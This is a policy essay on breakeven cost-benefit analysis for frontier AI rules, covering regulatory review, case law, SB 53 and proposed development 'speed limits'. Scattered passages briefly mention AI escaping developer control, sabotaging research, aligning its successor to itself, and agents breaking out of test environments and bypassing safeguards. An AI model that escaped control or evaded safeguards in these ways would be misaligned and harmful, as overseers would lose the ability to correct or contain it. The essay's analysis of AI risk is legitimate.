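The masks seem well worth buying, but nearly all of the estimated benefit depends on the guess that the chance of death is 1 percent. A best guess is much more useful alongside a breakeven value, which shows how wrong the guess can be before the decision changes. The masks are worth their cost if the chance of death is at least 0.165 percent, so the official's guess could be six times too high and requiring them would still be right. If the guess had been 0.2 percent, the masks would still pass, but a small overestimate would change the decision.

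An agency could also choose its guesses to get the answer it wants. Masur and Posner acknowledge this risk, and imagine one agency valuing a headache at $1,000 and another at a cent. They propose requiring each agency to revisit its guesses after a fixed period, perhaps one year or five, and having OIRA defer less to agencies whose guesses often prove wrong.

### Learning when nothing happens

This remedy works best for frequent harms, such as headaches, which an agency can count after five years. In that time, the agency usually can't tell whether a rule against a rare disaster has had any effect.

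Suppose that the yearly risk is 1 percent without a rule, and officials think it equally likely that the rule has halved the risk or left it unchanged. Five years pass without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the chance that the rule works becomes

0.995⁵ ÷ (0.995⁵ + 0.99⁵) = 50.6%

The chance that the rule works starts at 50 percent and would rise to only 56 percent after 50 years without a disaster. If a disaster happened in the first year, the chance would fall to 33 percent, which is still far from proof that the rule is useless. OIRA couldn't judge an agency's guesses on such evidence, and a biased agency could keep its preferred estimate for decades.

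Agencies can partly avoid this problem by guessing at the steps through which a rule is supposed to work. Masur and Posner propose something similar for school lunches, where the regulator would estimate how many children eat the healthier food, how much it improves their diet, how that affects their health and what the improvement is worth. A survey can check the first estimate within months.

The same approach suits a rule that prevents disasters through incident reports. Auditors can check each step from report to warning to response, even if no disaster has occurred. If the agency assumed that half of those warned would act, and an audit finds that only one in ten did, the estimated number of disasters prevented falls by four fifths. Officials can then compare the lower estimate with the breakeven value they already have.

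## How the White House and the courts treat a breakeven finding

A federal agency that expects its rule to break even must still get the rule through OIRA, and opponents may then challenge it in court. Both OIRA and the courts have let through many rules whose benefits had no dollar estimate. For a frontier AI rule that depended on a breakeven calculation, the lack of such an estimate would probably be less of a threat today than President Trump's caps on regulatory costs, which leave out benefits, and judges who doubt that Congress authorized the rule.

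### Review by OIRA

OIRA seldom blocks a rule. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules they sent for review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. Some withdrawals have nothing to do with costs and benefits, and an agency can revise a withdrawn rule and resubmit it. A missing dollar estimate hasn't usually stopped a rule either. Cecot and Hahn (2020) found that agencies had quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018.

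OIRA is more likely to ask for changes. Sunstein mentions in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that it had about fifty staff when he ran it. With so few people, it relies heavily on the analysis that agencies send. If an agency puts the cost of a rule at $500 million and describes the benefit only in words, reviewers can easily press for a cheaper version. A breakeven value helps the agency respond, especially if the agency shows separately what each stricter requirement would have to achieve.

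The president's wishes often matter more than the analysis. Bridget Dooling, who used to work at OIRA, wrote in 2021 that its staff talk of "getting rolled" when political judgments override theirs. Presidents also differ in how strict they want the office to be. Under George W. Bush, OIRA returned 14 rules in 2001 but only four in 2002. Until 2025, then, a frontier AI rule that the president wanted was unlikely to be stopped because its benefits had not been valued in dollars.

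### When an agency must offset the cost

The executive order that requires ten repeals for each new rule changed this. Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, told agencies how to apply it in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. Agencies must still weigh benefits against costs for both new rules and repeals. But they must also offset the full cost of each significant new rule with savings from repeals, even if the rule would easily break even. From fiscal 2026, they must also stay within a yearly cost allowance set by OMB.

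The offsets can also raise the breakeven value, because repealing a rule gives up its benefits. Suppose an AI rule costs $100 million a year and the agency repeals rules that cost the same amount. Stawasz points out in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the fiscal 2023 rules with dollar estimates for both benefits and costs had benefits of at least $49 billion and costs of at most $19 billion, a ratio of about 2.6. If the repealed rules were similar, the public loses about $260 million a year in benefits, and the AI rule must deliver that much, instead of $100 million, for the package to break even.

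This applies only if the AI rule causes the repeals. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reviewed nine deregulatory actions from Trump's first term, when agencies had to make two repeals for each new rule. Officials said eight of the nine would probably have happened anyway. An agency can also save surplus repeals for later. If it already has enough, the new rule costs the public nothing extra, and its breakeven value stays at $100 million.

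The same review found that the first-term orders changed little at most of the five agencies it studied, though they led the Coast Guard to give 13 projects lower priority. A ten-for-one requirement is harder to meet. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that it is also unlawful because it makes agencies consider whether there is room under a cap, which Congress never told them to weigh.

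Even AI rules that cost little may be subject to the requirement. It covers "significant" rules, and a rule can be significant because it raises new legal or policy issues. Clark says that OIRA may exempt a rule with trivial costs, and gives the example of $50,000 in total. The 5,000 hours of paperwork in the Commerce Department's AI reporting proposal would cost about ten times that every year.

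An agency might instead say that its AI rule protects national security, since the order exempts such rules. Clark sets two conditions. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, and a breakeven analysis could show this without putting a dollar value on security. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public comment period. Few rules that take years to prepare would meet this second condition. CISA's cyber incident rule, for example, has already been through public comment. Because Congress required that rule and set a deadline for it, CISA may be able to issue it first and offset the cost later.

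### What courts ask of an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In its 1983 *State Farm* decision, quoted in *Center for Auto Safety v. Peck*, the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

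Judges apply the test leniently. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, called it "highly deferential" in a case about a trucking safety rule. The trucking industry thought the rule was too strict and campaigners thought it was too weak, but the court upheld nearly all of it. Revesz and Livermore (2020) report that a typical administration wins about 70 percent of challenges to its rules. Most challenges concern procedure or legal authority, so the 30 percent that agencies lose is a poor guide to how often judges reject a cost-benefit analysis.

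Courts can't enforce the executive orders that require these analyses, but an agency that uses its analysis to justify a rule opens that analysis to review, as the Mercatus Center notes. *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by Cecot and Viscusi, quotes decisions that suggest a serious flaw can make a rule unreasonable, but that courts are reluctant to overturn a complex rule because of one wrong number. One passage in the prison rape analysis confused a 15-year total with a yearly one, and a court probably wouldn't have overturned the rule for that. A rule would be at much greater risk if the agency made the same mistake in its main result and relied on it.

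### A missing cost and an immeasurable benefit

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring companies to include shareholders' candidates for the board in their voting materials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had written a long cost-benefit analysis but hadn't estimated what companies would spend on opposing those candidates, even though evidence from earlier contests was available. The court criticized the SEC for failing even "to hazard a guess" about which estimates were right. It also found that the evidence didn't support the benefits the SEC expected.

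Read broadly, the decision requires an agency to quantify costs and benefits and show that the benefits are larger. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017) reads it more narrowly. A statute required the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court allowed for cases in which an agency can't quantify an effect.

Two years later, the same court upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule that collected data partly to help prevent financial crises. The challengers complained that the commission had not quantified this benefit. The statute told the commission to consider costs and benefits, but the judges replied that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and that Congress makes it clear when it wants a rigorous quantitative analysis.

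The two decisions are compatible because the SEC had failed to estimate a cost for which it had evidence, while the commission had failed to measure a benefit that nobody could measure. The second case is the more encouraging precedent for AI incident reporting, which would also collect information to prevent a rare disaster. The first shows the risk of not estimating costs carefully, which a breakeven analysis requires anyway.

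In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected a rule on disclosing share buybacks. The SEC had said it couldn't quantify many of the rule's effects, and the court faulted it for not properly considering commenters' suggestions for quantifying them. An agency that calls the benefits of an AI rule unquantifiable will therefore probably have to answer every serious proposal for estimating them.

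### Whether breakeven analysis is enough

None of these three decisions depended on a breakeven calculation, so they only suggest how a court would treat one. Sunstein thinks an agency would be "on firm ground" if it had good reason to call a benefit unquantifiable and then did a reasonable breakeven analysis. He calls this the simplest way to defend a rule whose priced costs exceed its priced benefits, but he doesn't think courts should normally require such an analysis. In his view, the Department of Transportation's list of unpriced benefits was enough to defend the rear-view camera rule.

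He thinks a court has little reason to demand numbers for a rule that costs less than $10 million, but more reason if the cost is $100 million or $500 million. He also thinks judges should rarely demand a full quantitative analysis of a disclosure rule. On this view, a frontier AI rule that only required reports could probably survive judicial review with its benefits described in words. A rule that kept models off the market for months, at a cost of billions of dollars, would need a much fuller defense.

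Sunstein makes an exception for financial crises. He says a $600 million rule would be safer in court with a breakeven analysis, but that courts shouldn't insist on one because a crisis would be so damaging. This is a weak reason, because the size of the loss is already an input to the calculation and doesn't show that the rule makes a crisis less likely. If a huge loss excused agencies from doing the analysis, the excuse would be strongest for human extinction, and agencies could use it to defend almost any rule meant to prevent that.

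The breakeven threshold alone may not satisfy a court either. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit rejected a trucking agency's claim that its rule would bring a "sufficient benefit", because the agency's assumptions were "patently illogical". A court could also reject an AI agency's claim that its rule needs to prevent only one disaster in 200 years, if the agency never explained how the rule would prevent any. An agency that admitted it had chosen at random because it knew too little would probably lose, because ordinary administrative law, as Sunstein notes, treats such a choice as arbitrary.

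Courts may also consider whether an agency analyzed alternatives to its rule. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned a ban on asbestos partly because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given no numbers for milder options, such as warning labels. The decision rested on a statute that required the least burdensome adequate rule, and Sunstein doubts that it was right even under that statute. Still, an agency that wanted to ban a type of AI model would be safer in court if it also calculated how much more the ban had to achieve than a reporting rule.

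### Questions that a breakeven value can't answer

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the agency's evidence and reasoning, but even an excellent breakeven analysis can't make a rule lawful if Congress didn't authorize it.

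A breakeven finding might even hurt an agency in court. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs especially clear authority to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An agency that justified an AI rule by multiplying a tiny change in risk by a loss of $4.4 quadrillion would give its opponents a good argument that the question is major. A smaller loss figure would be easier to defend, though the rule could still count as major because of its cost.

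Revesz (2025), who ran OIRA under President Biden, describes how agencies prepared for such challenges. They wrote more about similar earlier rules to show that they were using an established power. They also made much more use of severability clauses, which keep the rest of a rule in force if a court strikes down part of it. An agency that includes such a clause should calculate a breakeven value for each part of the rule. Suppose an AI rule combines a $5 million reporting requirement with a $500 million testing requirement, and together they break even. If a court strikes down the reporting requirement, the benefits of testing alone have to justify the remaining $500 million, and the agency may lack the incident reports that would have made the tests more useful.

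### The calculation for a repeal

Repealing a rule saves its costs but gives up its benefits. The agency should therefore ask how much protection the repeal would have to remove to cancel out the savings. For example, repealing a $5 billion-a-year rule that guards against a $1 trillion financial crisis is a mistake if it raises the yearly risk of a crisis by more than 0.5 percentage points.

The threshold for repealing a rule is often lower than the one for adopting it, because companies can't recover money they have already spent. If $2 billion of the $5 billion is the yearly equivalent of what companies have already spent on equipment, the repeal saves only $3 billion a year, and an increase of 0.3 points cancels the savings. Clark tells agencies to exclude these sunk costs.

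His accounting rules also leave lost benefits out of the savings. If an agency has traditionally counted lower medical bills as a benefit of a rule, it must not subtract the higher bills from its savings when it repeals the rule. The same usually goes for fuel savings from efficiency standards. This keeps the bookkeeping consistent, and agencies are supposed to consider the lost benefits separately, but it makes the savings a bad measure of whether a repeal is worthwhile. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings, about seven times the previous year's record.

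The largest recent example is EPA's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it the emission standards for motor vehicles. The government estimated the savings at $1.3 trillion. The New York Law Journal (2026) traces that figure to EPA's impact analysis and criticizes it for leaving out the benefits. At $13.2 million per life, about 98,000 deaths from the lost protection would cancel those savings. The number would be higher if many of the deaths were far in the future and EPA discounted them.

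In November 2026, researchers writing in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated part of the loss. They calculated that repealing the standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants would do about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, on top of the damage to the climate. If all of that came from the vehicle standards, climate damage of $520 billion would be enough to cancel the savings. But some of it comes from power plants, which the $1.3 trillion doesn't cover, so the true threshold for climate damage is somewhere between $520 billion and $1.3 trillion. (This also assumes that both estimates use the same years and discount rate.)

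EPA has given several reasons for its decisions. It said that the 2009 finding had "unreasonably analyzed the scientific record", according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). The National Law Review reports that EPA also says that its experts found no material benefit from complying with the greenhouse gas rules, and that recent Supreme Court decisions probably make its old reading of the Clean Air Act unlawful. According to the New York Law Journal, EPA cited "scientific uncertainty" when it weakened rules on fine particles, and it no longer puts a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing them.

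EPA's reasons for repeal differ in strength. If the benefits of the old rules are immaterial, the repeal easily passes a breakeven test, and scientists can debate whether they are immaterial. If the old rules were unlawful, EPA may have to repeal them whatever the cost. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a repeal, because the lost protection could just as easily be worth more than the savings as less. An agency that no longer trusts its estimates of health benefits could still publish the breakeven threshold and explain why it expects the lost benefits to fall below it.

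Farber has objected to such omissions since Trump's first term, when he coined the term "benefit-blind analysis" in *The Rise of Benefit-Blind Analysis* (Legal Planet, 2018). In November 2026, *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber, 2026) called EPA's claims of huge savings "a house of cards", and *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber, 2026) said that agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. The $780 billion estimate supports his objection on air pollution, though it doesn't by itself show that the savings are smaller than the losses.

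### Faster repeals and fewer chances to object

In October 2025, OIRA made repeals easier with *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, which cut the limit on its own review from the usual 90 days to 28 in most cases, and to 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. OIRA also told agencies to repeal unlawful rules without public comment, on the ground that no comment could make them lawful. It recommended a cost-benefit analysis in such cases as an extra defense against lawsuits, but an agency that relies on the law alone may never calculate how much protection the public would lose.

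OIRA also encouraged agencies to count the "liberty" that a repeal gives people and companies, describing it in words if they can't quantify it. Stawasz objects that this double-counts. If a repeal lets people buy more goods or buy them more cheaply, the savings already include the value of that to them. Adding liberty raises the amount of lost protection needed to cancel the savings. His objection is convincing for ordinary market choices. It is weaker for freedoms that people value for their own sake, but an agency that adds those should also count the freedom of people whom the old rule protected.

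OIRA's better argument is that a rule may turn out to cost more, or achieve less, than the agency predicted. That is a good reason to revisit rules on frequent harms. But when a rule is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, experience soon shows its costs but provides little evidence about its benefits.

The courts apply the same test to repeals as to new rules. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that bases a repeal on its reading of a statute must also persuade judges that the reading is the best one, as Saving Seafood (2025) notes. By one count that Revesz and Livermore cite, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent of its regulatory cases by July 2019. But Harvard EELP's *Notice and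 Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that many of the current repeals take effect before judges can review them. If such a repeal raises the risk of a catastrophe, the public bears that risk while the case continues, and a later victory in court may not undo the repeal's effects.

### AI measures outside this system

Many measures on frontier AI never go through this process. When companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, no agency issues a rule, so nobody has to compare costs with benefits. Acts of Congress don't go through it either, and courts ask only whether they are constitutional. If a statute tells an agency exactly what to require, the agency must require it even if the breakeven result is bad.

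Executive Order 12866 also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on importing or exporting non-defense goods. A rule on exporting commercial AI chips therefore doesn't become exempt just because it is meant to keep them from a rival country. The rule might still avoid the ten-for-one requirement, which has its own exemption for foreign affairs.

State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act aren't subject to the Administrative Procedure Act or OIRA review. Companies can challenge them in federal court on other grounds, for example by arguing that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. A breakeven value might be useful evidence in such a case. Rules that New York's new AI office writes under the RAISE Act could also face a challenge in the state's courts, which apply a similar test of arbitrariness to state agencies.

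## Breakeven calculations for frontier AI laws, and how they are misused

Nobody appears to have published a breakeven calculation for a particular frontier AI bill or rule. The closest in purpose is a RAND report from October 2025, which applies the breakeven question to broad approaches instead of a bill. According to RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a page listing the organization's work, the report explores what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

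*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even at a risk of about 1 percent, society as a whole should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. Like Jones's simplest estimate, this figure is for removing the whole risk, so it doesn't show whether a law that removes a small part of the risk is worth its cost.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates something much nearer to a breakeven value, though for companies and not for a law. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much one more month of delay must lower the risk of catastrophe before AI companies would accept it. If all of them slow down together, the month costs them 0.25 percent of what they stand to gain, because they receive it later. A catastrophe would destroy all of it, so

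0.25% of the stake ÷ the whole stake = 0.25%

A company racing two others needs a cut of 8.3 percent to break even, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the market. These percentages are cuts in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Gan leaves out what customers lose from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the AI companies, so the result is a breakeven value for those companies. Society's could be much higher or lower.

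### A disclosure law like SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

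At $13 million per death, 50 deaths come to $650 million, so the two thresholds are similar in size. They set the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, but the breakeven calculation requires the average loss, which could be far larger.

California plans to spend about $2.7 million a year on SB 53, and the highest cost estimate for the Commerce Department's AI reporting proposal was $12.2 million for 15 companies. These add up to about $15 million. Rounding up to $20 million leaves some room for the risk frameworks that SB 53 requires and the Commerce proposal didn't. The $20 million excludes any cost from delayed products, which seems reasonable for a law that mostly requires documents.

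$20 million ÷ $1 billion = 2 percentage points a year

$20 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000 a year

| Average loss | Cut needed each year | Baseline risk needed if the law removes 10% of it | Baseline risk needed if the law removes 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 points | 20% a year | Two disasters a year |
| $11 billion | 0.18 points | 1.8% | 18% |
| $100 billion | 0.02 points | 0.2% | 2% |
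| $1 trillion | 0.002 points | 0.02% | 0.2% |

*Illustrative cost of $20 million a year.*

If disasters barely met the legal definition, SB 53 would break even only if one happened about every five years and the law prevented a tenth of them. The case for the law therefore depends mainly on much larger disasters, even if they are rare. For example, if 99 disasters in 100 cost $1 billion and the other costs $1 trillion, the average cost is about $11 billion, and the $1 trillion disaster accounts for more than 90% of it.

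A tenth is also a generous guess for the effect of a disclosure law. If large developers already do most of what SB 53 requires, as its sponsors said, the law mainly prevents them from stopping. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that developers would otherwise drop safeguards that remove 10 percent of the risk. If the law always prevents this, it removes 2 percent of the risk on average. For a $1 trillion loss, the law then breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.1 percent a year instead of 0.02 percent. Many people would still find a 0.1 percent risk believable.

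### A wait before a new model helps build the next one

A law that slows development has a much higher threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposes five elements for a federal law on frontier AI. They include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, which would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself and said it might increase the number.

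Suppose that each wait costs $10 billion. To break even against a $1 trillion loss, it must lower the probability of the disaster by

$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1 percentage point

To break even, each wait must lower the risk by one percentage point, which is 500 times the cut that SB 53 needs, assuming the same loss from a catastrophe. If new models trigger two waits a year, the two waits together must lower the risk by two points.

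The $10 billion may be too high. A 75-day wait would delay the next model by less than 75 days, because researchers can keep working with older models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if researchers lost all of that help during the wait, they would still do about 37 days' worth of AI-assisted work, so the next model would arrive about 38 days late. For that delay to cost $10 billion, the next generation of models from all the companies covered would have to be worth nearly $100 billion a year more than the current one. If the improvement is worth $10 billion a year, the delay costs about $1 billion, and the required cut falls to 0.1 points.

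On the other hand, the delays add up. If each generation takes 38 days longer to arrive after the one before, the fifth will be more than six months late. An analyst who counts only the first delay will leave out most of the cost.

Whether the delay would lower the risk enough is harder to say. Gan models a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing research enough to add a month would lower that chance to about 73 percent. If the hazard is scaled down so that the chance at full speed is 25 percent, adding a month lowers it by about 1.3 points. Both reductions exceed the one point needed, so a month's delay costing $10 billion would pass the breakeven test.

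The result depends on Gan's assumption that safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate during a delay, which makes every later model safer. Without that learning, an extra month raises the risk because it only exposes the world to existing systems for longer. A law that imposed a delay but let developers ignore safety research might therefore fail however little it cost.

A rule's timing matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Moving computing power into safety research early lowered the risk most consistently. A pause combined with safety research cut the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. Late delays were less reliable, but they helped when safety research became more productive as models improved or computing power grew, or when the danger continued after the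 takeoff.

A wait might do less than these models imply, since it slows only the research that the newest AI model would have helped with. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or create severe risks. If automation adds little speed, the wait has little downside but also little benefit.

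Gan's figures also help explain why Anthropic settled for 14 days. A company that waits alone bears the full commercial cost while its rivals carry on, and Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A breakeven calculation for a law should therefore use the effect of making every company wait, not that of Anthropic's own policy.

Any extension of the wait should be tested separately. If 75 days cost $10 billion and the cost is proportional to the length of the wait, moving from 60 days to 90 costs another $4 billion and must lower the risk by another 0.4 points to break even. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They point out that this would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. That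 benefit is plausible, but if the cost stays proportional, extending the wait from 90 days to nine months would have to lower the risk by about another 2.5 points.

### Estimates of the baseline risk

Expert estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is vary widely. The surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites had medians of 5 or 10 percent. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, uses 75 percent in a worked example of a rapid takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats about 1 percent as consistent with the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is very small.

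An analyst can't put any of these figures straight into the SB 53 table, which uses a yearly risk. A 5 percent risk is about 0.05 percent a year if spread evenly over a century, or about 0.5 percent a year if spread over ten years. At a loss of $1 trillion, SB 53 breaks even at either yearly risk if it removes a tenth of the risk. If it removes only a hundredth, it breaks even at 0.5 percent a year but not at 0.05 percent.

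Another problem is that most of the estimates are about human extinction or a permanent loss of control, while SB 53's definition starts at 51 deaths. A disaster that meets the legal definition should be at least as likely as extinction by the same route, and is probably much more likely. But most disasters that meet the definition would be far smaller than extinction, so including them lowers the average loss. An analyst who combines a high probability of at least 51 deaths with the loss from extinction will greatly overstate the law's benefits.

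Some survey results aren't probabilities. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They then say that "these respondents" put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. That figure comes from a different survey, and the 2022 survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

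Near misses could give better evidence about smaller disasters. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. These events make it harder to argue that an incident on SB 53's scale is very unlikely. Estimating how often such an incident would occur requires estimates of how many near misses happen and what share could have done $1 billion of damage.

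### Evidence on how well the rules work

To illustrate how effective regulation could be, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example of a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates and the government caps that risk. In the example, the regime lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan adds a lower case, in which the probability falls from 25 percent to 10 percent, and stresses that the numbers are illustrative inputs.

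If the figures were right, cutting the risk of a $1 trillion loss by 15 percentage points would justify spending $150 billion on such a regime over the takeoff, and cutting it by 35 points would justify $350 billion. But the size of the cut is somebody's judgment. It also applies to a regime with the power to stop dangerous work, so supporters of a disclosure law can't use it to justify their proposal.

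An improvement in safety might lower the risk by less than it appears to. In one of Gan's calculations, more productive safety research lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 63 percent. But companies then race faster because speed has become less dangerous, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. An analyst who ignored this response would overstate the benefit by a third.

There is almost no evidence on how well disclosure laws work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and the experts expressed limited optimism. The survey took place in January and February 2025, before California and New York passed their laws, and it collected opinions rather than results. It is therefore weak evidence about SB 53, but it is a reason not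 to assume a large effect.

The incident reports that these laws require may also miss relevant events. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the European rules also have important limits. LawAI also points to the danger of underreporting after a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. If a narrow legal definition excludes an incident, the developer may never report it, leaving others without a warning.

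Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws but said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". This suggests that one of the laws' main corporate supporters expects them to remove only a modest share of the risk. The laws could still pass the breakeven test, because a law costing $20 million can be well worth having even if it leaves nearly all of the danger in place.

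Legislators had some warning of this gap. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report cautions that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Breakeven analysis can't remove that dilemma, though it does show that adopting a cheap measure early wastes little money if the measure proves ineffective or unnecessary.

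### Using scenarios to fill in the missing numbers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose getting the missing inputs for frontier AI by inventing disaster scenarios and asking professionals to price them. They think the usual problem, not knowing the probability of a disaster, is only part of the difficulty, because analysts haven't yet imagined many of the disasters that could happen. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is about the worst possible.

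Under the proposal, one team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what might stop them. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and what it would cost. Officials then combine the results, and the process repeats with new stories. Separating the groups prevents the writers from estimating the likelihood of their own stories.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. A regulator can calculate the expected yearly loss from each type of disaster, and then the part of it that a rule would prevent:

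| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Share the law prevents | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on cloud providers | 1% | $50 billion | 2% | $10 million |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 1% | $10 million |
| AI escapes control | 0.05% | $2 trillion | 0.5% | $5 million |

*Invented figures.*

The total is $25 million a year, so a disclosure law costing $20 million more than breaks even. It still breaks even without the third scenario, which is the hardest to estimate. But if that scenario is left out and the law prevents only 1 percent of cyberattacks, it does not break even. Officials would then know to find out how incident reports help stop cyberattacks, instead of arguing about whether AI might escape control.

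The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the yearly "data call" of the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario, and most insurers must estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Estimated losses totaled more than $240 billion in an earlier scenario, in which an attack on nuclear plants released radioactive material. If a disaster would cause $240 billion in losses, a $20 million law breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 12,000.

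The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. The threshold for an AI version to pay for itself seems low. At the higher price, it would need at least a 1 in 1,400 chance each year of preventing officials from either imposing a useless $10 billion delay or rejecting a law worth $10 billion more than it cost.

The data call collects estimates of what a given attack would cost, so it provides the loss L but not the probability p or the law's effectiveness e. Insurers also count only insured losses, so they miss much of the harm to people without cover. Under Carpenter and Ezell's proposal, underwriters would also estimate probabilities, but with no record of similar disasters to work from. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would restrain alarmism by giving little weight to implausible stories. It may, although a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem likely. To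 estimate effectiveness, the underwriters should price each story twice, once with the proposed law in force and once without it, and they should not know which answer the sponsors want.

### Setting a limit on the risk

Governments could instead decide how much risk they will accept. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps in AI regulation. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit, enforced by outside assessors, that requires companies to create less than a 1 percent existential risk per month.

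A risk limit of one percent a month allows an 11 percent risk over a year and more than 16 percent over an 18-month takeoff. The limit is not a breakeven value, because it doesn't depend on what compliance costs. But if the government can enforce it, the limit sets the risk that remains under the law, so an analyst doing the breakeven calculation has to estimate only the risk without the law.

In Gan's lower case, the risk is 25 percent over 18 months, with three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. The monthly risk is about 0.5 percent for the first 15 months, when the limit changes nothing, and about 7 percent in the last three, when companies must reduce it by six sevenths or stop. Nearly all of the cost and benefit therefore falls in those final months. Averaging the risk over all 18 months gives 1.6 percent a month, which makes the limit appear to cut the risk by 0.6 points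 every month.

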